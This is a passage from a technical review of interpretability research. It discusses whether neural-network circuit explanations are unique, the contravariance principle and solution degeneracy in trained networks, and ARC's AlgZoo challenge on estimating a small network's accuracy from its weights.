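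Circuits for rare tokens were larger, and each band had connections that the others lacked, but these connections also helped on tokens from other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between bands also worked, which suggests that the model represents the relevant information in the same way for rare and common tokens. Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits, so part of the variation came from the search.

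A method that fails to find differences might be unable to detect them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The models had to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from memory. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same analysis then detected a difference in function as well as in structure. They conclude that circuit searches sample from a class of interchangeable subgraphs. However, their circuits consist of connections between whole components, so the analysis could have missed differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

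The number of rival circuits therefore overstates the number of rival mechanisms, at least on this task. But alternative circuits are not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique. It varies seven defensible analytic choices, tests the resulting circuits directly, and finds that they are not functionally equivalent.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied the exhaustive approach to pretrained models by limiting it to 12 neurons at a time, which have 4,096 subsets. The models answered two-step questions. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model must connect the tower with France and France with Paris. Copying the 12 neurons' activations from the simpler question "which country?" usually made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Among the questions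 where this worked, 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B had two subsets with no neuron in common that could each change the preference.

Such alternatives were more common when the right answer had only a small lead. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where it led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results. The standard is also weaker than the one for XOR, because a set of neurons that can push the model towards another answer need not be the set that normally produces the right one. Two such sets are therefore not necessarily rival explanations of how the model answers.

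### Bracket languages and the view from a single component

Enumeration lists explanations but does not show what they have in common. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) mathematically described the best solutions to one task, which is to continue sequences of balanced brackets (Dyck languages). For example, "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. Before closing a bracket, the model has to know the type of the most recent unclosed bracket.

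A programmer would solve this with a stack. Each opening bracket goes on top of a pile and comes off when its partner arrives, so the top bracket is always the next to close. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that attend to this bracket, which suggested that transformers imitate a stack.

Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer does not need such a head. They assumed a first layer that outputs only each bracket's type and depth, where the depth is the number of brackets open at that point. The second layer then adds up contributions from all earlier positions. Since a completed pair has no effect on what may come next, its two contributions should cancel. Each contribution is an attention weight times a value vector, so the vectors can cancel at every position only if the ratio between the two attention weights stays the same. In terms of the keys k and queries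 q that determine attention, this means:

(k_open − k_close) · (q_x − q_y) = 0

Here "open" and "close" are the two brackets of a pair, and x and y are any two closing brackets at which the model might make its prediction. Under mild assumptions, any model that predicts optimally for sequences of every length must meet this balance condition. Conversely, a model that meets it can predict optimally if the MLP after the attention layer is large enough.

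The proof that the condition is necessary starts by supposing that a completed pair leaves a small remainder instead of cancelling. Inserting the same pair thousands of times makes the remainders add up until they dominate the sum. Layer normalisation then rescales the sum to a fixed length, which shrinks the unmatched bracket's contribution towards zero. The correct next bracket still depends on the unmatched one, so the model must eventually fail.

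Many attention patterns satisfy the condition. The most extreme is uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight. After "[()", the contributions of "(" and ")" cancel, and what remains indicates that "[" is still open. A researcher who inspected this attention map would see nothing related to brackets. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed this way reached over 99% accuracy.

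Ordinary training did not favour the stack pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on two types of bracket, up to four levels deep. All of them chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of the attention patterns did not resemble a stack. To measure how much they varied, the researchers averaged the squared difference between attention maps from 40 random seeds on one sequence:

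| Model | Average variation |
|---|---|
| random attention patterns | 2.85 |
| trained, without position information | 2.27 |
| trained, with position information | 2.20 |
| trained, with the first layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |

The first three values are close together, so the ordinary models varied almost as much as random patterns. Restricting the first layer reduced the variation about ninefold. Wen and colleagues suspect that the structural constraint causes this reduction, which fits the premise that a restricted architecture leaves fewer solutions. But even with the first layer restricted, the patterns changed considerably when the researchers used a different learning rate or a different way of encoding type and depth.

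Looking at a weight matrix instead of an attention map does not solve the problem. Wen and colleagues considered a large transformer with random weights, four times as deep as a target transformer. With high probability, one can make it approximate the target by setting some of its weights to zero. Half of its layers then approximate the target's computation, and the other half, which can be anywhere in the network, only pass information along. For any single matrix, one can therefore prune the large network into two models that compute different functions but share that matrix exactly, so the matrix alone is not enough to determine which function a model computes.

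This result shows only what can exist, since transformers are not trained in practice by pruning random ones to meet a specification. It also applies only to what Wen and colleagues call myopic methods, which examine components in isolation. They note that their results do not contradict work that traces a whole circuit, such as Nanda and colleagues' analysis of modular addition.

The balance condition is a useful explanation of the network as a whole, even though it leaves the attention pattern largely open. On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, the ordinary models did much worse, and those that violated the condition more made more mistakes. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for changing the prediction when a completed group of brackets appears at the start. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long sequences.

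### Stricter tests

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to their results. One is to make the criteria for causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, stricter. Under this theory, an algorithm describes a network if there is a translation from the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps such that interventions on either have matching effects. A stricter version could require a match under more kinds of intervention or accept only simple translations.

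The choice of translation is critical. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on the translation's complexity. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently powerful translation can then recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's steps itself, so we learn nothing about the network from its success.

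Sutter and colleagues showed this on indirect object identification. When they allowed complex translations, language models with random, untrained weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Allowing only linear translations prevents this, but some networks seem to store information in non-linear ways, which a linear test would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. But they found that trained models need simpler translations than random ones for a perfect score, so accuracy would be more informative if reported with the complexity of the translation.

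Enumerating neurons avoids this problem because it assigns steps to neurons and does not search for arbitrary functions of their activations. The 159 mappings for XOR show that ambiguity still remains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes this ambiguity to overdetermination, which means that several mechanisms in a network are each sufficient for the same behaviour. The paper proposes testing the network further, usually through more targeted interventions.

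The enlarged counting network is an example. If h₂ alone carried the "not both" step, setting h₃ to zero would leave the step intact, but it disables the step. The same test on h₂ rules out the claim that h₃ alone carries it. The remaining explanation is that h₂ and h₃ carry the step together, which the minimality rule had excluded. The ambiguity in this case came from the choice of test rather than from the network.

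Méloux and colleagues also discuss requiring an explanation to pass several complementary tests. Yavuz shows how a single test can mislead. He selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answers questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects were similar when he rephrased the questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depends on these neurons, but there is no evidence that they hold information about any particular capital.

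Additional tests can shorten a list of explanations, but they may leave more than one, or none if every candidate fails at least one test.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict the network's behavior or change it as intended. Two different explanations can do this equally well, just as an engineer may use two different models of the same bridge. This won't satisfy people who want to know how the network really works, and for them Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter criteria.

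*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports the pragmatic view but argues for more precision. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, built to answer a set of questions. The researcher has to specify those questions, the kinds of explanation she allows and how she measures errors. She should also run the same analysis on a network with random weights. If the method finds an equally good explanation there, it has not detected anything the trained network learned. The pragmatic standard is stricter than it first appears, because an explanation that succeeds on one set of questions may fail on another.

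The weakness of the pragmatic view is that people often use explanations for purposes no one tested. Two explanations can agree on every input a researcher tried and still predict different behaviour on new inputs or after a change to the network. The choice between them then matters, particularly if others rely on it. *Explanation Multiplicity* discusses explanations that companies file with regulators, where a different but equally defensible analysis could have produced a different official statement.

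Some questions do not require choosing an explanation. Sun and Toneva test whether two models share an algorithm, which they present as easier than identifying the algorithm. They argue that if a small model and a large one pass, researchers could interpret the small one and apply the result to the large one. The ambiguity would remain in the small model, but an exhaustive search is most practical there.

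*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, calls for researchers to disclose the assumptions behind those claims. Anyone who patches activations to find a circuit assumes that the chosen components include every causal pathway, that patching does not activate a normally dormant pathway, and that the metric measures the property of interest. *Position* notes that Wang and colleagues did not state the first assumption for their GPT-2 circuit. Their own tests suggest that it was false, since removing selected heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

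## Whether smaller networks or simpler tasks narrow the solutions

When Méloux and colleagues trained a small network on more logic gates, fewer explanations fitted it. A related argument from neuroscience is that fewer networks can solve a harder task. If this is right, researchers who reduce a task to a single computation to narrow the solutions are instead allowing more of them.

### The contravariance principle

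The layers of a network trained to recognise objects predict the activity of neurons in several visual areas of the primate brain, although the training used no brain recordings. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) explain this by arguing that recognising objects in natural scenes is so difficult that any two systems able to do it are likely to work in similar ways. They call the general rule the contravariance principle, because the number of solutions falls as the difficulty of the task rises.

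Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. A therefore cannot have more solutions than B, a principle they describe as a tautology. In their example, telling two geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background constrains a network far less than sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

Their practical advice conflicts with the use of minimal tasks. They warn that a reduced task "may admit many spurious solutions" and recommend using the challenging, realistic task from the start. They are concerned with models of the brain, where a solution is spurious if the brain does not use it. The warning also matters to researchers who expect other networks to have learned the same solution, but not to someone who only wants to explain what one particular toy model learned.

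The tautology does not support the full principle, however. It applies only when one task includes the other, as computing XOR together with AND includes computing XOR alone. Neither addition modulo 59 nor addition modulo 113 includes the other, because a network that solves one does not solve the other. Fewer solutions also need not be more alike. If three solutions lie at 0, 5 and 10 on a line, the average distance between them is 6.7, and removing the middle one raises it to 10.

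Training might not sample the solutions evenly either. If it always found the same solution to an easy task, networks trained on that task would be more alike than networks split between the only two solutions to a hard task. So we need experiments to settle whether harder tasks make trained networks more similar.

### An experiment with 3,400 networks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran such an experiment on four tasks from neuroscience:

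| Task | What the network has to do |
|---|---|
| flip-flop | remember the last non-zero input on each of several channels |
| delayed discrimination | indicate which of two pulses, separated by a delay, was larger |
| sine wave generation | produce a wave at a given frequency |
| path integration | track a position from a series of speeds and directions |

In each condition, they trained 50 networks from different random initial weights and stopped each one when its error reached a threshold set for the task, so the networks they compared performed about equally well.

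They made every task harder by adding input and output dimensions, usually as independent channels, so that a flip-flop network had to remember 32 values instead of 3. They also made delayed discrimination harder by lengthening the delay and, in a separate test, by requiring the network to output the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. These changes roughly fit Cao and Yamins's definition, since a network that can remember 32 values can also remember 3.

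Huang and colleagues measured solution degeneracy at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the trial length, or the delay in the delayed discrimination task, and calculated each network's error. Behavioural degeneracy is the standard deviation of these errors across the 50 networks. A low value means the networks do about equally well on long trials, though they could still make different mistakes.

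To compare the networks' dynamics, Huang and colleagues recorded how each network's activations changed over time and fitted a matrix that predicts the next state from recent ones. They then rotated or reflected one network's matrix to bring it as close as possible to another's, and averaged the remaining distance over all pairs of networks. This method can distinguish two networks whose states lie on the same circle if one stays in place and the other keeps moving around it. As a check, they compared two sets of recordings from the same network and found distances about a tenth of those between different networks.

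At the level of weights, they compared the matrices W₁ and W₂ that hold the connections between a network's neurons. Since the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, they first looked for the renumbering P that makes the matrices most similar:

distance = min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖

The double bars stand for squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks made the networks more alike in their dynamics but less alike in their weights. They also varied network width, added penalties on the weights, and changed the strength of feature learning. In feature learning, a network reshapes its initial random features, though it can solve some tasks by keeping those features and adjusting only how it combines them.

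| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| wider network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| sparsity or low-rank penalty | more alike | more alike | more alike |

A sparsity penalty pushes many weights to zero, and a low-rank penalty reduces the weight matrix to a few dominant patterns. Both discourage features that the task does not need, and both can make networks more consistent without changing the task.

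The effect of difficulty on dynamics is good evidence for contravariance, because it appeared in all four tasks and for all three ways of raising difficulty, and also when networks had to predict a chaotic system. But the measure gives an average distance rather than a count of algorithms, so fifty networks that use loose variations of one algorithm could score as more varied than fifty that split between two similar ones. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several qualitatively different solutions to future work. They also found that difficulty had no consistent effect on a measure that compares activity without regard to its order in time. They argue that such a measure misses how recurrent networks compute. This is reasonable, but the support for contravariance still depends on what one compares.

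### Why the weights moved apart

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the experiment, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest two reasons why weights diverge while dynamics converge. First, a harder task requires more combinations of weights to be right at once, so each solution occupies a smaller part of a larger space and the solutions lie further apart. Second, harder tasks force more feature learning, so networks move further from their different starting points and their final weights are more dispersed.

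Huang and colleagues varied the strength of feature learning while keeping the task the same. Stronger feature learning also made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike, as the table shows. On longer trials, networks with stronger feature learning did worse and their errors varied more, perhaps because they had fitted the training trials too closely.

Some of the differences in weights may not be differences in computation. These networks use tanh neurons, and because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing the signs of a neuron's constant and all its incoming and outgoing connections leaves the network's output unchanged. The distance measure accounts for renumbered neurons but not for reversed signs. Two networks that differ only in these signs would be scored as different, and the score would be higher if training had made their weights larger. The weight results therefore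 do not show that harder tasks lead to more varied mechanisms.

### A theorem about matching units

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalize part of the principle. They compare two networks, A and B, layer by layer. The units in each layer apply a ReLU or a smooth version of it.

The comparison uses each unit's weighted sum before the ReLU. Layer A in one network matches layer B in another up to an affine map if each unit's value in B is a weighted sum of the values in A plus a constant, with the same weights and constant for every input in the task. This is looser than a one-to-one match, where a unit's value equals that of a single unit in the other network apart from a constant factor, because a unit in B may correspond to a mixture of many units in A.

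For ReLU networks, a unit counts as used if the task's inputs make its sum positive in some cases and negative in others, and if the next layer takes some of its output. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if A and B match up to affine maps at two adjacent layers, every used unit in A's earlier layer has a one-to-one match in B. Let d be the number of units in that layer of A, and m the smallest number of used units with which a network of this architecture can solve the task to the required accuracy. Then:

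share of matched units ≥ m / d

The proof for ReLUs relies on the function's bend at zero. Suppose A has two units with the sums x and y, while B's units have the sums x + y and x − y. The two layers match up to an affine map. But after the ReLU, A's outputs bend where x or y is zero, and B's bend along the two diagonals. Affine maps can't remove or move a bend, so the next layers of A and B can't match if they use these outputs. If the next layers do match, the bends must be in the same places, which requires matching units.

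With made-up values for m and d, the theorem gives these guarantees:

| | m | d | guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| small network | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| wide network, same task | 6 | 60 | 10% |
| small network, easier task | 2 | 8 | 25% |

The guarantee therefore depends on how much the task demands relative to what the layer can hold. In the wide network, the theorem still guarantees a match for at least six of the 60 units, but it does not imply that the other 54 differ. If the network used all 60, all 60 would have a match.

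The assumption that two adjacent layers already match is strong, because two networks that solve a task by different algorithms may not satisfy it. Real networks rarely match exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version in which the guaranteed share falls as the mismatch grows. For transformers, they find that one-to-one matches can be expected inside MLPs and attention heads but not among the coordinates of the residual stream. This fits the earlier observation that one can rotate the stream without changing the model.

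### From the last layer back to the first

Another of their theorems replaces the assumption about adjacent layers. If two networks match up to an affine map at the last layer, and the layers before it are minimal, the units in those earlier layers match one to one. Roughly, a layer is minimal if none of its units duplicates what others do. The argument works backwards from the last layer, because a disagreement in an earlier layer would normally show up in the next one.

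There are exceptions, but weights drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of being one. Training does not draw weights at random, so it could favour the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why it would, but leave the question open. In the approximate version, the error can also grow with each step back through the layers. If it could double at each of three layers, the term subtracted from the guarantee would be 64 times as large, because it depends on the square of the error.

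Modular addition shows how strict the condition on the last layer is. A Clock network's logits depend only on a + b, whereas a Pizza network's also depend on a − b. Two inputs with the same sum can therefore have identical logits in the Clock network but different ones in the Pizza network, which means no function can map the Clock's logits to the Pizza's. Two Clock networks with different key frequencies also fail to match, since an affine map can't turn a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. All these networks are perfectly accurate, but accuracy requires only that the right answer have the highest logit, while the theorem requires the whole pattern of logits to match.

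The two XOR networks from the beginning, the counting network and the difference network, have the same output on all four inputs. Their middle layers don't match, because only the counting network has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0). This does not refute the theorem, because its argument for ReLUs depends on where a function bends, and four separate points don't determine that. The networks behave differently on inputs between 0 and 1. At a = b = ½, for example, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. A harder task that also specified the answer there would exclude at least one of them, as contravariance predicts.

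### Width within and between networks

For a fixed task, the formula m/d favours narrow layers. Cao and Yamins informally suggest something similar: a network trained on a fairly simple task can also be constrained by making it smaller, ideally just large enough to succeed. But Huang and colleagues found that wider networks were more alike.

These results don't directly contradict each other, because a lower guarantee is compatible with high agreement. Wider networks normally do less feature learning, which makes their dynamics less alike, so Huang and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rates to keep feature learning roughly constant as width changed. With the ordinary scaling, wider networks were still more alike on most tasks, but on the three-channel flip-flop task, the widest networks learned fewer new features and their dynamics became less alike.

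The finding about weights and width is weaker than it looks. To compare networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divided the distance between two weight matrices by the number of weights. If the typical difference between corresponding weights were the same at every width, the distance would grow in proportion to the number of neurons, n, but the number of weights is n². The score would then fall as 1/n, so networks with 256 neurons would score a quarter as much as networks with 64, even though their weights were no more alike. The results for dynamics and behaviour do not have this problem.

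*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) examines redundancy inside a single network. The researchers trained "student" networks to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, with a wider teacher making the task more complex. They then counted how many directions in the space of weights, each a combined change to many weights, they needed to recover most of a student's performance. While the student was narrower than the teacher, each added neuron brought 21 parameters and raised this count by 10.8. Once the student was as wide as the teacher, each added neuron raised the count by only 1.7, except when the researchers required a very close match in performance.

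So extra width beyond what the task demands is mostly redundant, but the extra neurons may still be in use. When Matveev and colleagues removed individual weights or whole neurons, the number of parameters they had to keep still grew with width. They suggest that the redundancy is spread over many neurons. A wide network might then use nearly all its units on a task that a few could solve, and m/d would be far below the true share of used units. On handwritten digits, where the difficulty is unknown, the number of important directions kept growing with width.

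Wider networks can therefore resemble each other more and still be harder to explain. For example, two networks could each contain ten copies of each of six necessary units. Their overall dynamics could be almost identical, but a researcher could attribute each step in either network to any of ten units or to various combinations of them. This would fit both the similarity that Huang and colleagues measured between networks and the steep rise in the number of explanations for a single XOR network as it became wider. Nobody has yet made both measurements on the same networks.

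### Solutions that training rarely finds

Easy tasks might still produce consistent networks if training strongly favors one of the many solutions. Researchers call a tendency toward solutions with a simple structure a simplicity bias. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) looked for solutions that training misses because of this bias. For each of three tasks, they first trained 40 recurrent networks in the usual way, varying the seed and the scale of the initial weights. On each task, the networks converged on essentially the same solution, which earlier studies had also reported.

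They then trained a new network on the same task with a penalty for resembling a standard one. The penalty measured how well weighted sums of the new network's activity could reproduce the standard network's activity, leaving out the part that directly drives the output. If it had instead measured how well the standard network's activity predicts the new network's, the new network could have kept the standard solution and lowered the penalty by adding irrelevant activity.

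The penalised networks worked differently from standard ones. In the three-channel flip-flop task, a standard network had eight stable states, one for each combination of remembered values, arranged like the corners of a cube. The first alternative network had no stable states at those corners and relied on oscillations. In a task that required remembering an angle, standard networks held the angle as a fixed position on a ring of states, while in the first alternative network the activity that encoded the angle kept rotating.

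Standard networks usually did better than the alternatives under the conditions they had been trained on, and the alternative flip-flop networks made small but visible errors. However, the first alternative on the angle task clearly outperformed the standard networks when both the noise and the demand on memory were high.

A simpler task makes the role of training easier to see. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied linear networks that receive a number z as a brief pulse and have to output z after a delay τ. The task doesn't constrain the output at any other time. Even one neuron can do this in many ways. If its connection to itself has strength α and its input weight is b, its activity at the end of the delay is z · b · e^(−(1−α)τ), so the only requirement is:

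b · e^(−(1−α)τ) = 1

For a delay of 2, the neuron can hold the value steady, with α and b both close to 1. It can also have no connection to itself, start at 7.4 times the value and decay to the right level by the end of the delay. With 100 neurons, there are 10,200 weights and still only one equation.

Qian and Pehlevan show that, under certain assumptions, training from small initial weights leads to a network version of holding the value steady, which is close to the solution with the smallest weights. When they instead minimised the network's total activity, the best solutions passed the signal through a chain of activity patterns and amplified it around the time of the readout. These solutions need large weights and are more sensitive to noise. All of these solutions perform the task, and which one the network learns depends on the training method.

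This supports the premise, in the case for minimal tasks, that training selects among algorithms in a regular way, which may be enough for someone who wants to know what standard training produces. But it also weakens the case, because agreement between seeds is then poor evidence that the task has only one solution, and a different training method might produce another.

The bias varies in strength. The networks that Turner and colleagues trained on interval timing developed several kinds of solution. Yamaguti and Nakamura cite a memory task on which networks stored information either in their firing rates or in the timing of their activity, depending on the initial weights and training settings.

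The simplicity bias also affects how to interpret Huang and colleagues' experiment on difficulty. Networks in that experiment had the most varied dynamics when trained on three-channel flip-flop, the easiest version tested. Yet all the standard networks in Qian and Pehlevan's 2025 study solved the three-channel version in the same basic way. The variation among networks trained on the easiest version may therefore consist mostly of small differences within one type of solution. If so, harder tasks made the networks more uniform without reducing the number of algorithms that training finds.

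### Shrinking the task and the network together

Researchers who build toy models usually shrink both the network and the task. Shrinking the network lowers d, which raises the guaranteed share, m/d. Simplifying the task lowers m, which reduces that share. If both fall by the same factor, for example m from 60 to 6 units and d from 80 to 8, the share stays at 75%. If the researcher then simplifies the task until it needs only two units, the share falls to 25% unless they also narrow the layer.

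The same ratio complicates comparisons with pretrained models. Predicting ordinary text is a far more demanding task than choosing between two names, but a language model also has far more capacity. Yamins and Nayebi guess that m/d is often moderate or high in large models, because these models keep improving as they grow. They have not measured the ratio, but suggest testing their guess by narrowing or pruning individual layers. Knowing that a model had little spare capacity overall would still not tell us how many ways it could carry out one particular behaviour.

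Researchers can simplify the task first, then shrink the network until training fails and keep the smallest network that succeeds. This may still leave more than one solution. For example, the counting network and the difference network are both the smallest possible size for computing XOR with one hidden layer. Training can also fail on a network that is large enough to represent a solution, so the smallest network that learns a task may have more capacity than the task requires.

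Even a task small enough to write out in full can leave a lot unspecified, and researchers can make it more demanding without making it harder to understand. They could specify the answer on intermediate inputs, such as a = b = ½ for XOR. They could also specify the output at more moments in time, which would exclude many solutions to the recall task. The extra output in delayed discrimination had a similar effect, making the networks' dynamics more alike.

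Modular addition would be a good test of how the two kinds of simplification interact, because researchers can already tell Clocks from Pizzas automatically. They could vary the width of the network and the number of sums it computes at once, train many seeds at each combination, and count the algorithms that appear. Zhong and colleagues did part of this by varying width and attention, but kept the task the same.

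## Testing whether a small model has been fully explained

Nanda and colleagues left some neurons in their modular-addition network unexplained. Whether such an explanation counts as complete depends on how much it may leave out. To decide, researchers can predict the network's accuracy from its weights and check how close the prediction is, or use the explanation to prove that the network is accurate. They can also test their tools on networks whose algorithm they chose themselves.

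### Estimating accuracy from the weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies neural networks mathematically, released *AlgZoo* as a challenge to the field. *AlgZoo* is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC argues that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partially understanding very complex ones.

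For ARC, an explanation of a trained model is an estimate of its loss or accuracy that follows from the model's structure, which ARC calls a mechanistic estimate. If a network chooses among ten positions, "10%" is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, though a very crude one. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network that takes n-bit inputs. Suppose a rough argument from the network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate should be only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the known structure connects those 100 inputs to the rest. Even if the network outputs 1 on every input, a mechanistic estimator can give 1 as its estimate only with an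 explanation of why.

Sampling is also the benchmark for mechanistic estimates. ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, some mechanistic method can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computation. To prevent the advice from just containing the answer, ARC requires the same advice to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

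Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare output. Suppose a network produces a dangerous output only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. A researcher who knows this can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Without that knowledge, the researcher would need around 10¹⁸ samples.

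### Surprise accounting

Matching sampling is a practical goal, and ARC usually considers it easier than full understanding. Its criterion for full understanding is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines as follows:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are measured in bits. The first adds one bit for each fact the explanation relies on that was as likely to be false as true. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

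ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The two halves of the circuit receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit returns TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. If each answer had been equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, that result would have a surprise of 256 bits.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of explanation | Surprise given explanation | Total |
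|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| also how the NOT gates are arranged | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| also how the AND and OR gates are arranged | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate returns TRUE for three of its four input combinations, so noticing the OR gate makes each TRUE less surprising. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates barely improves the total by itself, but combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. Since a statement or its negation is always true, nothing is left to explain.

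ARC compares an explanation's total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Here, someone choosing the gates at random would need 23 even-chance choices to come out right, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation than one that totals 23 bits. The same rule can make a lookup table acceptable, because if a network has memorised unrelated facts, there may be no explanation with a lower total than the list of facts.

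The totals depend on which alternatives one considers. The OR gate takes one bit to specify because AND was the only alternative, and it would take more if the circuit could have used other kinds of gates. For trained networks, the amount of optimisation is also hard to measure, though the number of bits in the weights is an upper limit.

### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. It also built a version by hand for lists of two. The two neurons, p and q, start at zero, and each input x updates them together:

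- p becomes ReLU(x − p + q)
- q becomes ReLU(−x + p − q)

At the end, the logit for the first position is p − q and the logit for the second is q − p. For the inputs 3 and 1, the calculation goes like this:

| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 |
| after reading 3 | 3 | 0 |
| after reading 1 | 0 | 2 |

The logits are −2 and +2, so the network picks the second position, which holds the smaller number. With the inputs reversed, the neurons end at (2, 0) and the network picks the first position. For any two inputs, p ends as ReLU(second − first) and q as ReLU(first − second). These are the comparisons the difference network used to compute XOR, in the opposite order.

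The trained network has 10 parameters and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 inputs. After rescaling, its weights have the same signs as those in the hand-built network but different sizes. ARC showed that the difference between its two logits always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive. These coefficients take different values in six regions of the input plane. In four of the regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. The mismatch causes errors only in thin wedges next to the line x₀ = x₁. These wedges cover about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all directions, or 1 in 13,000. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach this precision.

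The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise, and almost none remains beyond it. Checking ten signs and comparing four weights with 1 accounts for 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four regions adds 4, and the two near-equalities add about 11 each. ARC considers the network fully understood because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, so 40 bits is a plausible amount of optimisation. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the least certain part of the claim.

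The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is 98.5% accurate. ARC did not think that checking every region was an adequate explanation here, and used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. To make sure this was not luck, ARC added noise to the weights many times and averaged the errors of its estimates over the altered networks. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy.

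Region-by-region analysis becomes impossible in deeper networks because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. The explanation would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

### The network with 432 parameters

The model in ARC's largest case study has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out approximately what five of its neurons do. Neurons 2 and 4 together store the largest number so far, counting zero as the starting value. Neuron 7 stores the gap between that maximum and the latest number. Neuron 6 stores the same gap but ignores the number just before the latest one.

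With ARC's approximate weights, the inputs 3, 7 and 5 give these values:

| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Neuron 7 shows that some earlier number exceeds 5 by 2. Neuron 6 shows that without the 7, nothing exceeds 5. Together they imply that 5 is the second-largest number so far. Neuron 1 follows the same pattern but leaves out the number two places before the latest.

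ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network that computes such a maximum for each of the ten positions that could be left out. It reaches 99% accuracy but needs 22 neurons, six more than the trained network. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one. The approximations also introduce errors that grow for more complex neurons, and ARC has not explained how these errors combine.

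ARC therefore has no good estimate of the network's accuracy. A researcher who concluded from the leave-one-out pattern that the network always finds the second-largest number would estimate 100%, which is 4.7 percentage points too high. Sampling only about 20 inputs typically gives an error that small. By this standard, knowing the general idea of an algorithm is far from enough, because the estimate also has to account for the network's mistakes.

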